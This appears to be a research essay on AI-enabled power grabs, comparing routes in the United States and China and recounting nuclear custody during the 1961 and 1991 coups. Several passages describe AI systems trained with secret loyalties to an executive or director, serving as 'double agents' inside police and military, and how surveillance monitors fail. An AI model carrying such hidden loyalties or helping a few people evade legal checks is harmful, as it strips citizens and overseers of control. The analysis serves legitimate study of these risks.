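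But Brownlee and Miao say this defence works when politicians keep the army in its barracks and avoid large-scale armed repression. An elected leader usually needs his generals for that kind of repression, and he may worry that they will refuse or remove him. With automated police and surveillance, he would need them less. Rival parties might still win more votes, but that would not help them if nobody could make him leave.

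### Would AI make the United States more like an oil state?

Some countries, known as rentier states, already get much of their money from a source, usually oil, that doesn't need most citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens of these states are less involved in politics because they pay little in taxes, and that rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. They expect governments that live on AI profits to behave similarly.

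*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. It exaggerates in saying that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies have used oil money to make many citizens comfortable, while leaving them very little power over who governs. For a country made rich by AI, that lack of power may be a more relevant warning than poverty.

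Research on democratic survival partly supports the comparison. Przeworski and Limongi excluded six countries that got at least half their income from oil, so their famous result doesn't cover countries like these. Brownlee and Miao found that high income protects democracy when it does not come from oil or similar resources. Svolik found that takeovers by elected leaders tend to happen in new democracies that are rich in natural resources or have presidential systems. Treisman's evidence is weaker, since oil and gas income was associated with a higher risk of breakdown in Freedom House's data but had no clear effect in the other datasets he used.

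Norway shows that the comparison has limits. It was an established democracy before it found oil, and in 2025 it had one of the three highest scores on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, so strong institutions can evidently survive a resource boom. But Norway continued to tax its people and still needed its workers, soldiers and officials. A country that automated most of their jobs would lose protections that Norway kept.

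AI wealth also has owners who might resist a coup. An AI company is harder to seize profitably than an oil field, because its value depends on skilled staff, foreign customers and a steady supply of new chips, nearly all of which pass through Taiwan. Shareholders could lose a lot if a president ignored property rights, and they could pay for lawyers, newspapers and opposition campaigns. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would also have to keep those companies willing to pay.

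This would be a real check on a president acting alone, but it would give power to owners rather than to citizens in general. The owners might prefer a deal in which he protected their property and they gave him the AI he needed. And if one of the owners was plotting the coup, the money and computing power that were supposed to restrain a president would be used to carry it out.

Their resistance would also depend on their number. A few very large shareholders could easily act together for their own benefit, which millions of small ones would find hard. If AI moved income from wages to a small number of owners, inequality would rise too. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found that unequal countries are more likely to suffer democratic backsliding, on every measure of inequality they used. Treisman found no link between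 pre-tax income inequality and complete breakdown. Both findings could be right if inequality helps elected leaders weaken a democracy but rarely decides whether they can end it.

These economic changes would probably come later than the danger from exclusive access to AI. A small group could gain a large advantage in planning or hacking while most people still had jobs, paid taxes and served in the army. The old protections would then still work against any plot that needed many people to cooperate, as Yoon's did. Those protections would be much weaker once AI had taken over the work, even if the country was richer than ever.

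## What routes to a power grab exist in the United States?

American law spreads power so widely that nobody could take over the country using only what they already control. A president commands the armed forces but not the state officials who count votes, and the head of an AI company has a powerful model but no police. Anyone trying to seize power would have to win over the people who hold the other powers they need, or use AI to do without their cooperation.

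| Who acts | What they already control | Whose cooperation AI would have to replace | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president | Armed forces, federal police and prosecutors | Officials and soldiers who would refuse unlawful orders | Congress, courts, states, voters |
| A president allied with a leading developer | All of that, plus a frontier model and its training | The same people, and the company's own staff | The same bodies, plus rival developers |
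| A company's leader | A frontier model, its training and a lot of money | Soldiers, police and officials, none of whom answer to a company | The federal government, cloud firms, staff |
| Senior officers | Particular units, bases and secret systems | Their own troops and commanders elsewhere | The president, other commands, Congress, governors |

### A president using the government's own AI

A president starts with the most power, because the law already lets the president direct soldiers, federal police and prosecutors. Forethought points out that governments often leave some of their legal powers unused for lack of staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully against chosen opponents. Suppose a tax agency can investigate only 1 in 200 of the firms that break a minor rule (an invented figure). With AI, it could prepare a case against all of them, and political appointees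 could decide which cases to bring. Each case might be sound. A defendant could complain of selective prosecution but would have to show that similar firms had gone free, and the government would hold most of the evidence.

At present, an investigator at the agency who is told to pursue only the president's critics can work slowly, resign or talk to Congress. AI loyal only to the president would do none of those things.

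The last steps of a power grab would be much harder. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with exclusive access to the best AI wins landslide elections, claims emergency powers after a crisis he secretly caused, and finally dissolves the legislature. An American president has no power to dissolve Congress, even in an emergency. Dissolving it would be openly unlawful, and he would need soldiers, police or machines to enforce it.

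### A president and a developer together

A company can refuse a president's demands, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government can investigate a company. If a president and a company became allies, neither would have much reason to check the other.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme version in which the federal government moves all frontier development into one project under its direct control. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Such a project would leave the president's opponents with no rival American developer to turn to, but Congress would probably have to fund it and could attach conditions.

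The partners would also have good reason to distrust each other. In another Forethought scenario, the government sets up a single AI project in 2030 and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces the researchers with AI, has it build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, and eventually turns the army's robots on the president. A president can dismiss or prosecute an executive, but whoever trains the model may decide whose orders it follows. A sensible president would therefore want his own people to watch the training, which would add possible witnesses to the plot.

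### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra argued in June 2026 that a company might not need a president's help to seize power. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use AI to find and fix software flaws because AI can discover so many of them. If one company's AI pulled far ahead of everyone else's, nothing else would be good enough to keep it in check, and people might have to rely, in her words, on "Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

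The company could use that position in two ways. It could sell the government an AI trained to obey the company's chief executive over the chain of command. Once the police and the army depended on that AI, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra thinks this is plausible, but only if AI progress becomes very fast.

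Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (January 2026), which its author describes as work in progress, makes the opposite case to Cotra's later post. It considers who could become a de facto world government by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It argues that a private company is the least likely candidate, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it once the danger is clear.

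Both arguments could be right, but at different times. While soldiers and police still do their own work, officials could shut down a data centre with a court order and a few marshals. Once the army runs on the company's model, the government can no longer rely on some of its superior force. So Forethought's argument holds only if officials act before the government depends on the model.

Federal officials can act quickly against a company they are watching. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to disable its two best models for everyone. It is less clear that officials would notice a danger in advance, since a company may never release its strongest models. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover models used only inside a company. That might give officials grounds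 to ask questions, though a company could dispute the interpretation.

Fast progress would also leave less time to respond. If a company would otherwise need two years to go from the first warning signs to threatening the army, research that moved ten times faster would cut that to less than two and a half months. Factories are harder to hide than research and harder to speed up, so building the weapons would probably take longer than that.

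Government intervention carries its own risk, because it would put the model in the hands of the executive branch. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company takeover, and expected the executive branch to gain a great deal of control over what the AI was trained to do. Forethought also expects the government to step in, and accepts that a government-run project would not face the constraints that a company does. The more likely intervention is to stop a rogue company, the more the danger shifts to presidents. This fits with nonplus's estimate that most of the risk comes from routes involving heads of government.

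### Senior officers with privileged access

Senior officers have troops and weapons but no lawful claim to govern. Some soldiers will obey a president's improper order because they aren't sure it is illegal. A general's order to move against the White House would be clearly illegal, so he would need AI to replace or deceive more people than a president would.

AI could help a coup leader most by keeping the plot small. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. A plot of 500 people would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of staying secret (0.98^500), while a plot of ten would have an 82% chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, so large plots do better than this, but they would still be much more likely to be exposed than small ones.

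Forethought worries about the few officers who might have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. It also suggests that a senior officer, or a president, could abuse the rules on buying equipment to build up a force that answered to him personally. To prevent this, it recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officers or need the approval of several, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. These checks would slow the response to a foreign attack, but applying them only to operations inside the United States would avoid most of the delay.

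A rebellious general would also face more opponents than a president attempting a power grab. The president could dismiss him, other commanders could move against him, and governors would have their National Guard units, part-time state forces that the president can call into federal service.

### What the law lets troops do at home

According to the National Constitution Center, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the federal military from acting as a police force unless the Constitution or Congress clearly allows it. Breaking the Act is a crime, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring the charges. The Act also doesn't cover civilian federal agents. A president can already send as many of them as he can recruit, and automation could remove that recruiting limit without a change in the law.

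The main exception is the Insurrection Act. According to The Washington Times (2026), it lets a president, under certain conditions, use troops against "any insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" in a state after ordering those involved to disperse. Presidents have invoked these powers in 30 crises. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson did so against the wishes of southern states, several of which were using police or the Guard to keep schools and universities segregated. According to PBS, the last use without a governor's consent was in 1965, when Johnson protected civil rights marchers in Alabama. A president could abuse this power, but presidents have also used it to protect citizens from state governments.

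In January 2026 President Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minnesota. States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act* says the threat followed protests against the deployment of 3,000 federal immigration personnel and the killing of an American citizen by an immigration agent.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Insurrection Act goes. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, calls the Act vague and says it gives the president broad power, though "not a blank check". Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue from its drafting history that it places substantial limits on the president. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, wants to replace the existing laws with a single statute that judges could enforce. An earlier proposal, *Reforming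 the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023), would let Congress and the courts check a president while still letting him respond quickly to a real emergency.

### Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland

In 2025 the Trump administration took command of National Guard units under a different law, which applies during an invasion or rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The administration said protesters against immigration enforcement had threatened and assaulted federal officers. Illinois and Chicago officials replied that their police had handled isolated protests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*.

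National Guard troops arrived in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025. California sued the next day, and a judge ruled against the deployment on 12 June, according to a later order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon suspended that ruling. The appeals court thought the president had probably acted lawfully, though his decision was not "completely insulated from judicial review", according to JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California* (2025).

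Sixteen months later, on 23 October 2026, the same court reached the opposite conclusion, holding that Trump's takeover of the California National Guard was likely illegal (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). Somin, who had criticised the earlier decision, welcomes the court's narrow definition of "rebellion" and its view that presidents deserve only limited deference. The judges were divided, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left months before.

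In Chicago, the courts stopped the deployment before it fully began. The president called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October 2025. A judge blocked the move, and an appeals court let the troops remain under federal control but not deploy. On 23 December, the Supreme Court voted six to three not to lift the block.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depends on the term "regular forces", which the majority thought probably meant the full-time military, not federal police. On that reading, a president would have to show that the military could not execute the laws, which makes sense only where the military may lawfully do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, and the government had named no statute that made an exception. It relied instead on the president's inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But it also maintained that such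 protection did not count as executing the laws, which made it hard to see how the Guard could be there to execute them.

Justice Alito wrote in dissent that the majority had not explained why that inherent power was not enough. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds and noted that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act. He warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use regular troops more often instead of the Guard. The majority also left open whether judges may question a president's finding that the facts justify sending troops.

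A judge had blocked a similar deployment in Portland, and the appeal was on hold until the Chicago ruling, according to SCOTUSblog. On 31 December President Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said federal forces would return if crime rose (JURIST's *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland* (2026)).

The administration lost in the end and removed the troops, which is good evidence that courts can still restrain a president. Before that, a temporary order kept troops off the streets in Chicago for more than two months, until the Supreme Court ruled, but troops stayed in Los Angeles because an appeals court had suspended the temporary order there. These cases took months, whereas South Korea's martial law lasted six hours, so courts are much better placed to stop a gradual takeover than a sudden one.

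A government that loses a case under one law can also try another. Tubman (2026), in *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement*, describes a memo on using Guard troops as immigration officers under a legal theory that no court has tested.

### Money, elections and governors

The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not approved, and limits army funding to two years at a time. Either chamber can cut off money by refusing to pass a funding bill. Removing a president is far harder, since it takes a House majority and two-thirds of the Senate. An army of machines would have a smaller payroll than a human one, but would still need money for electricity, spare parts and chips. However, a funding cutoff acts slowly, because weapons already in service keep working after the money stops.

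States run elections under their own laws, through thousands of local offices, so a president who controlled every federal computer would still not control the count. Federal law also bars troops from polling places, and a president cannot extend his term because the Constitution ends it at noon on 20 January. But these rules would not protect against a leader who uses far better AI to win over voters, because the votes would be genuine.

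Governors command their states' Guard units until a president lawfully takes them over, so the 2025 cases also protected the states' control of their own troops. A governor would be very reluctant to order those troops to fight federal ones, so state control probably checks a president mainly by preventing him from using the Guard.

### Which barriers need people to refuse?

All these rules depend on people to some extent, but on different people. The president could replace his own staff with loyal AI, but he could not lawfully replace a county clerk who counts votes or a judge who hears a case, because they do not work for him. The Posse Comitatus Act is more fragile because it depends mainly on soldiers and their commanders refusing to break it. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists mutiny against unlawful orders among the traditional safeguards that military AI could remove.

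Even if human troops do not mutiny, deploying them repeatedly causes problems for a leader. Angeloni and Tremitiere (2026) warn in *A Year Later* that using the military for domestic policing leads to escalation and disillusionment. A leader who used machines instead would not have to worry about disillusioned troops.

Legal barriers also make refusal easier. If Singh is right that officers watch one another before choosing a side, a public court ruling helps them refuse because each knows the others have heard it too. Even a court that works slowly can therefore matter in a crisis if it has already ruled on a similar case. If the officers were replaced, the ruling would remain in force, but fewer people would be in a position to act on it.

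When a president's term ends at noon on 20 January, he loses command of the armed forces, even if he disputes it. Human soldiers would be expected to obey his successor. Machines built to obey the office would do the same if a reliable source told them who held it, but machines built to obey the old president personally would still obey him.

Military AI trained to obey the law might replace human refusal as a safeguard, but Forethought asks what such a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. The Los Angeles case suggests how hard legality can be to settle, since one appeals court gave opposite answers in June 2025 and October 2026. Designers could have the machines refuse to use force at home until the dispute was settled. That would stop a plotter from using them, but it could also leave a lawful president without help in an emergency.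 Justice Kavanaugh imagined such an emergency, in which a mob is about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the police are outnumbered, and regular troops are too far away.

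## How do the routes differ in China?

An American president who tried to seize power would face judges, governors and election officials who do not work for him. In China, almost everyone with comparable power answers to the Communist Party, which already controls the army, the courts and the press. The party can cancel an election or close a newspaper without a coup, so the struggle would take place inside the party. A leader might use AI to make sure his senior colleagues could no longer remove him, or some of those colleagues might use it to remove him.

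On paper, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee could vote Xi Jinping out. Under the party's constitution, the committee, which had 205 full members when it took office in 2022, elects the general secretary and decides who sits on the commission that runs the army. A leader can lawfully loosen limits on his power, as when China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. But if the committee voted Xi out and he used AI to stay in power anyway, that would be a self-coup.

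Such a vote is unlikely, because anyone who proposed it would risk arrest. A Chinese leader is limited more by his need for generals, police chiefs and provincial party bosses to carry out his orders. Forethought points out that AI could replace even the loyal supporters of a coup, which would give the new rulers a more stable hold on power than any before them. A leader already in office could also use AI to replace his supporters.

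### The party's army

The PLA belongs to the party, which runs it through the Central Military Commission. Formally, the party and the state each have their own commission, but the same people sit on both and the party's holds the real power, according to *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026). Xi chairs both and has the final say.

Party control extends well below the commission. Each large unit has a political commissar who represents the party and shares responsibility with the commander, so an officer who wanted to march on Beijing would first have to win over or deceive the commissar. This protects the leadership by adding people to the chain of command, but automation would remove people from it, including some whose job is to prevent a coup.

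Soldiers' refusals have mattered less in China than they did in Seoul. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and other officers led the troops in. China had no parliament where opponents could use a delay to vote the order down.

Moves within the elite have needed far fewer soldiers. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, his successor Hua Guofeng and a few allies used the leadership's own guard unit to arrest Mao's widow and three other radical leaders. The plotters included the defence minister, so they had reason to expect the rest of the army to accept the result. But if a struggle at the top can depend on one guard unit, a plotter in Beijing might need to automate only a few hundred jobs rather than replace an army.

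### What the purges show

The current commission took office in 2022 with seven members, Xi and six officers. By October 2025 the party had expelled three of the officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman. In January 2026 it began investigating two more: Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. The legislature removed both from the state commission on 28 August, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

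The other survivor is General Zhang Shengmin. He is the only general left at the top, and he also helps run the commission's discipline inspectorate, which polices the others. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that in late October the Central Committee confirmed the earlier expulsions and promoted him to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. The purge also reached far below the top generals. Li cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the party had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

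The reasons are much less certain than the removals. The party accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal and taking huge bribes in return for promotions, according to *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The published charges do not include plotting a coup. Unnamed insiders told The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party, that the corruption charges were meant to distract from a power struggle. Both accounts could be partly true, since an official who sells promotions also builds a network of officers who owe him favours.

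Outsiders often have to guess who holds a command in the PLA. In November reporters identified new heads of its theatre commands, the regional joint headquarters, from their insignia and where they sat at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). In August CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. Outsiders who have to guess who commands a region are unlikely to know what AI the leadership uses or whose instructions it follows.

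The purges have probably made a military coup against Xi harder for now. Officers he has just promoted owe him their posts, and those in acting posts still need his approval. His most senior general also fell without visible resistance. This calm doesn't prove the army is loyal, because Singh's theory predicts it even when officers dislike a purge, if each expects the others to accept it. And a commander who expects to be purged next has less to lose by attempting a coup.

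Xi did all this with ordinary investigators and party meetings. His colleagues had therefore lost much of their ability to restrain him before AI could replace any of them. In China, AI may matter less for gaining personal control than for keeping it without relying on new generals who could become as powerful as the old ones.

### Loyal subordinates or good ones

The army lost two of its few generals with battlefield experience when Zhang Youxia and Liu left. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the purges had strengthened Xi's control but left key posts vacant and raised doubts about whether the army was ready for war.

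Autocrats have always had to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. A general who can win wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so rulers tend to pick loyal mediocrities and put up with a state that governs badly and copes poorly in a crisis. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that AI seems to offer two ways out. A ruler could use it to watch his subordinates more closely or to replace them. Gunitsky summarises the argument in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) and explains why he and Schneier doubt that either would free a ruler from the choice.

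Their main example of monitoring is a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Software like this can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. But the officials it monitored objected, and in 2019 local governments began to roll it back. Gunitsky suspects they did so because it worked too well.

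The episode shows that officials can defeat a monitoring system when the governments that run it depend on those officials. It is weaker evidence about a system run by the central leadership. Local officials could pressure a mayor who needed their help, but they would find it much harder to pressure a leader who had just removed his top general.

Gunitsky turns to Russia for examples of replacement. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state broadcaster RT, said that some of its presenters do not exist, need no salary and will never be arrested. Such presenters also won't protest on air, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials, but this is a forecast, and his job is to promote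 the technology. Reading the news is also far easier to automate than commanding a police force.

### The engineers behind the machines

Gunitsky and Schneier's main reason for doubt is that AI systems still need people to build, maintain and retrain them. A ruler who automates his ministries replaces many unreliable officials with a few engineers whose work he cannot judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and later auctioned off the empire.

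Such engineers could influence which threats the ruler hears about and whom the police arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds, and engineers who had made a deal with his challenger could delay its warnings. In China, the challenger might be a Politburo member. He would not need a better model than the leader's if the people who ran the leader's model helped him.

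A leader could reduce this danger by having two separate teams run two systems and comparing the results. But he would then have to trust twice as many people, and the teams might conspire. He could also use AI to watch the engineers, though somebody would have to train that AI too.

The objection may not hold for long. Gunitsky limits it to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon run themselves. If AI took over maintenance and training, the engineers would lose their leverage just as the officials had, and the ruler would depend on the AI's loyalty.

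Monitoring has another weakness, even if the engineers are honest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the government punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it is high, the government misses real threats. The article uses China as its example of a government that swings between the two, tightening control and then abruptly loosening it.

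In an invented example, 10 of an army's 2,000 senior officers are plotting a coup. Software with a low threshold catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the loyal officers, or about 100 people, so about eleven in twelve of the officers it flags are innocent. With a higher threshold, it flags only 0.5% of the loyal officers, or about ten people, but catches just five plotters. A leader who dismissed everyone on the longer list would lose about a twentieth of his senior officers and give the rest good reason to fear him.

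Someone also has to act on what surveillance detects. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that surveillance alone is not enforcement, because autocrats still rely on henchmen to carry out coercion, and those henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. This seems right about soldiers and police as long as China's drones and robots need crews.

AI surveillance could weaken civilian resistance in China well before any machine could replace a soldier. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root out officials who leak, stall and refuse to cooperate. Software can measure a clerk's delays from the records they leave, and a ruler can dismiss a clerk without a fight.

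### How the state controls developers

Private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build China's frontier models, so most of the engineers a leader would depend on work outside the government. The government still has several ways to control them.

The party has members inside the companies. Chinese law requires firms to accommodate party organisations, and the party's own rules call for a branch, often called a party cell, wherever at least three members work. A cell can report on managers and pass on the party's wishes, but its members may understand very little about how a model is trained.

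The state also decides which models reach the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This amounts to a licence, whereas the American framework for testing models is officially voluntary. But the Chinese rules do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so they are weakest for unreleased models, as in the United States.

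Officials can also intervene in a company's data handling, ownership and staff travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian report based largely on Bloomberg's sources, says the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed Beijing's permission for even short trips abroad. The government had earlier forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. The internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over their handling of user queries.

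The travel limits are part of a wider policy. On 15 September China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

Russia has treated its engineers more gently. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky explains that a regime can't know which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all. China's exit bans and Russia's subsidised mortgages both suggest that autocrats already see engineers as hard to replace. But a travel ban that keeps an engineer in the country can't make him work honestly, and it may give him a grievance.

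### Could a Chinese developer act alone?

A Chinese company would find it even harder than an American one to seize power by itself. In nonplus's view, the main obstacle is the company's own government. The Chinese government has people inside the company and controls whether its founders can leave the country. Judge Lin's court delayed the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, but no independent court would delay a Chinese order to shut the company down.

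The best-known precedent involves finance. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. An AI company with a model far ahead of everyone else's would have more leverage than Ma did, but it would still need to use it before officials moved against the company.

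A secret loyalty is harder to rule out. Officials can quickly detain an executive, but they may not be able to tell whether he has trained a secret loyalty into a model that the police already use. Close supervision of a company's staff helps only if the supervisors can understand what the staff are doing.

State control would also make it easier for a leader to get exclusive access to AI. Chinese companies now publish many of their best models, so a general or provincial party secretary can run much the same AI as the leader's office. If Xi ordered developers to stop publishing and give their newest models only to his staff, the developers would have little power to refuse. His rivals' best alternative might then be a foreign model, but using one could look disloyal.

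### An autocracy that overtakes the democracies

China's leaders could gain far more power through AI without any coup at home. In one of the two most likely routes nonplus describes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and gains too large an advantage for them to resist. The same people would still rule in Beijing, but they would also have power over other countries.

The Politburo had 24 members when it took office in 2022, so even collective rule by the whole body would fall within nonplus's limit of fewer than 25 people.

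China would start from about a seventh of America's compute. Even if its stock grew one and a half times as fast as America's every year, closing the gap would take nearly five years. Better training methods or a long pause by American developers could shorten that time. According to AFP, each country has accused the other of stealing its models' capabilities, but a country that only copies its rival cannot get ahead of it. If AI begins to speed up its own development while the United States is still ahead, catching up could become even harder.

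Success abroad could also lead to a self-coup. A leader whose AI had defeated foreign rivals might no longer need the Politburo, and could remove its members or ignore them, perhaps without anyone outside Beijing noticing.

The possibility also matters for coup risk in the United States, because fear of losing to China is the main argument for merging American AI projects and automating the armed forces quickly. Both steps would remove obstacles to a president seizing power.

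The table compares the two countries as they stand while both armies still depend on soldiers.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands the armed forces | An elected president, under laws and budgets set by Congress | Xi Jinping, as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission |
| Who must be won over or replaced | Soldiers, federal officials and the states that run elections | Senior party leaders, commanders, security chiefs and the engineers who run the AI |
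| Where developers stand | Private rivals that can refuse the government and sue it | Private companies with party cells, whose leading staff need permission to travel |
| Which checks remain | Congress, courts, states, elections and the press | Rivals inside the party, officials who stall and the leader's need for skilled people |

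## Who controlled nuclear weapons during the coups of 1961 and 1991?

Advanced states faced coups while holding a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, before frontier AI existed. When four French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, France had a nuclear device ready for testing in the Algerian desert. When plotters detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the Soviet Union had the largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Both coups collapsed within days, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. But for a time it was unclear who controlled the weapons, and historians still disagree about parts of both events.

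### The device in the Sahara

In early 1961, about 480,000 French soldiers, mostly conscripts, were fighting an independence movement in Algeria. Many officers had helped Charles de Gaulle return to power in 1958 because they expected him to keep Algeria French. In April 1961 he spoke publicly of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, Generals Challe, Jouhaud, Salan and Zeller began a putsch, and by morning they held Algiers.

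Technicians were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, reconstructed the events there in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), a book he edited with Henry Sokolski. A colonel ran the site, while General Jean Thiry ran the test and had his own line to Paris. But the site was also under the army's Sahara command for security and depended on Algiers for supplies. On 23 April the Sahara commander joined the rebels and told his units to obey Challe.

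Thiry therefore received opposite orders. The technicians had postponed the test to 1 May because the device was not ready, but Paris now wanted it on 24 April or as soon as possible afterwards, while Challe wanted it delayed. The physicist Yves Rocard, who helped lead the French nuclear programme, recalled that Challe telephoned Thiry and asked him to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels. Thiry gave a vague answer.

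Thiry settled on 25 April partly because of the weather. The desert was getting hotter, which threatened the measuring instruments, and the forecast winds were bad for the 24th. Tests took place at dawn, so each postponement delayed the test by a whole day. Pierre Billaud, a weapons engineer at the site, suspected that Thiry also used the forecast as an excuse to wait and see who was winning.

Some of the troops at Reggan sympathised with the rebels, so the colonel kept the armoured units in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. According to one engineer, the guarded convoy meant to carry the device's core to the test tower was empty, and a colleague drove the core there in his own small Citroën.

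The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. It produced about one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 the designers had expected, probably because of the haste and a sandstorm. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals had given up four hours earlier.

### How the putsch ended

On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle had appeared on television and radio in uniform and forbidden soldiers to obey the rebels. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to follow officers who had joined the putsch. Giving the order publicly helped, as Singh's theory would predict. Tertrais concludes that the generals gave up because they had limited support in Algeria and even less in mainland France.

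Writers have argued ever since about why France exploded the nuclear device that morning, though the device did not decide the outcome. The familiar account, that Paris destroyed it to keep it from the rebels, comes from a two-page article published in 1968. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) points out that the article relied largely on one participant, identified only as "Dr. X". Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism expert, talked to former French officials and concluded in 2008 that the story was false. He later returned to the question in a book described in RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013).

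Tertrais takes a position between these two. He thinks de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge, since a president who feared losing the device would have ordered its immediate destruction. The officers on the spot worried that the rebels might capture it, but Tertrais doubts that the rebels came close. He found no evidence that the generals had planned to seize the device, and they could not easily have used it as a weapon, because it depended on an automatic assembly mechanism in the test tower.

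Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, commenting on the case in the same book, are less reassured. They stress that the decision depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. I think they are right about custody, because the rebels' lack of interest was not a safeguard anyone had designed.

### Three briefcases

Thirty years later the Soviet Union had a much more elaborate system. Three men had briefcases containing terminals for authorising a nuclear strike: Gorbachev, the defence minister Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Yazov was one of the plotters, as was Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. It is less clear whether Moiseyev supported the coup. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes him as a supporter, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) published a correction after describing him that way.

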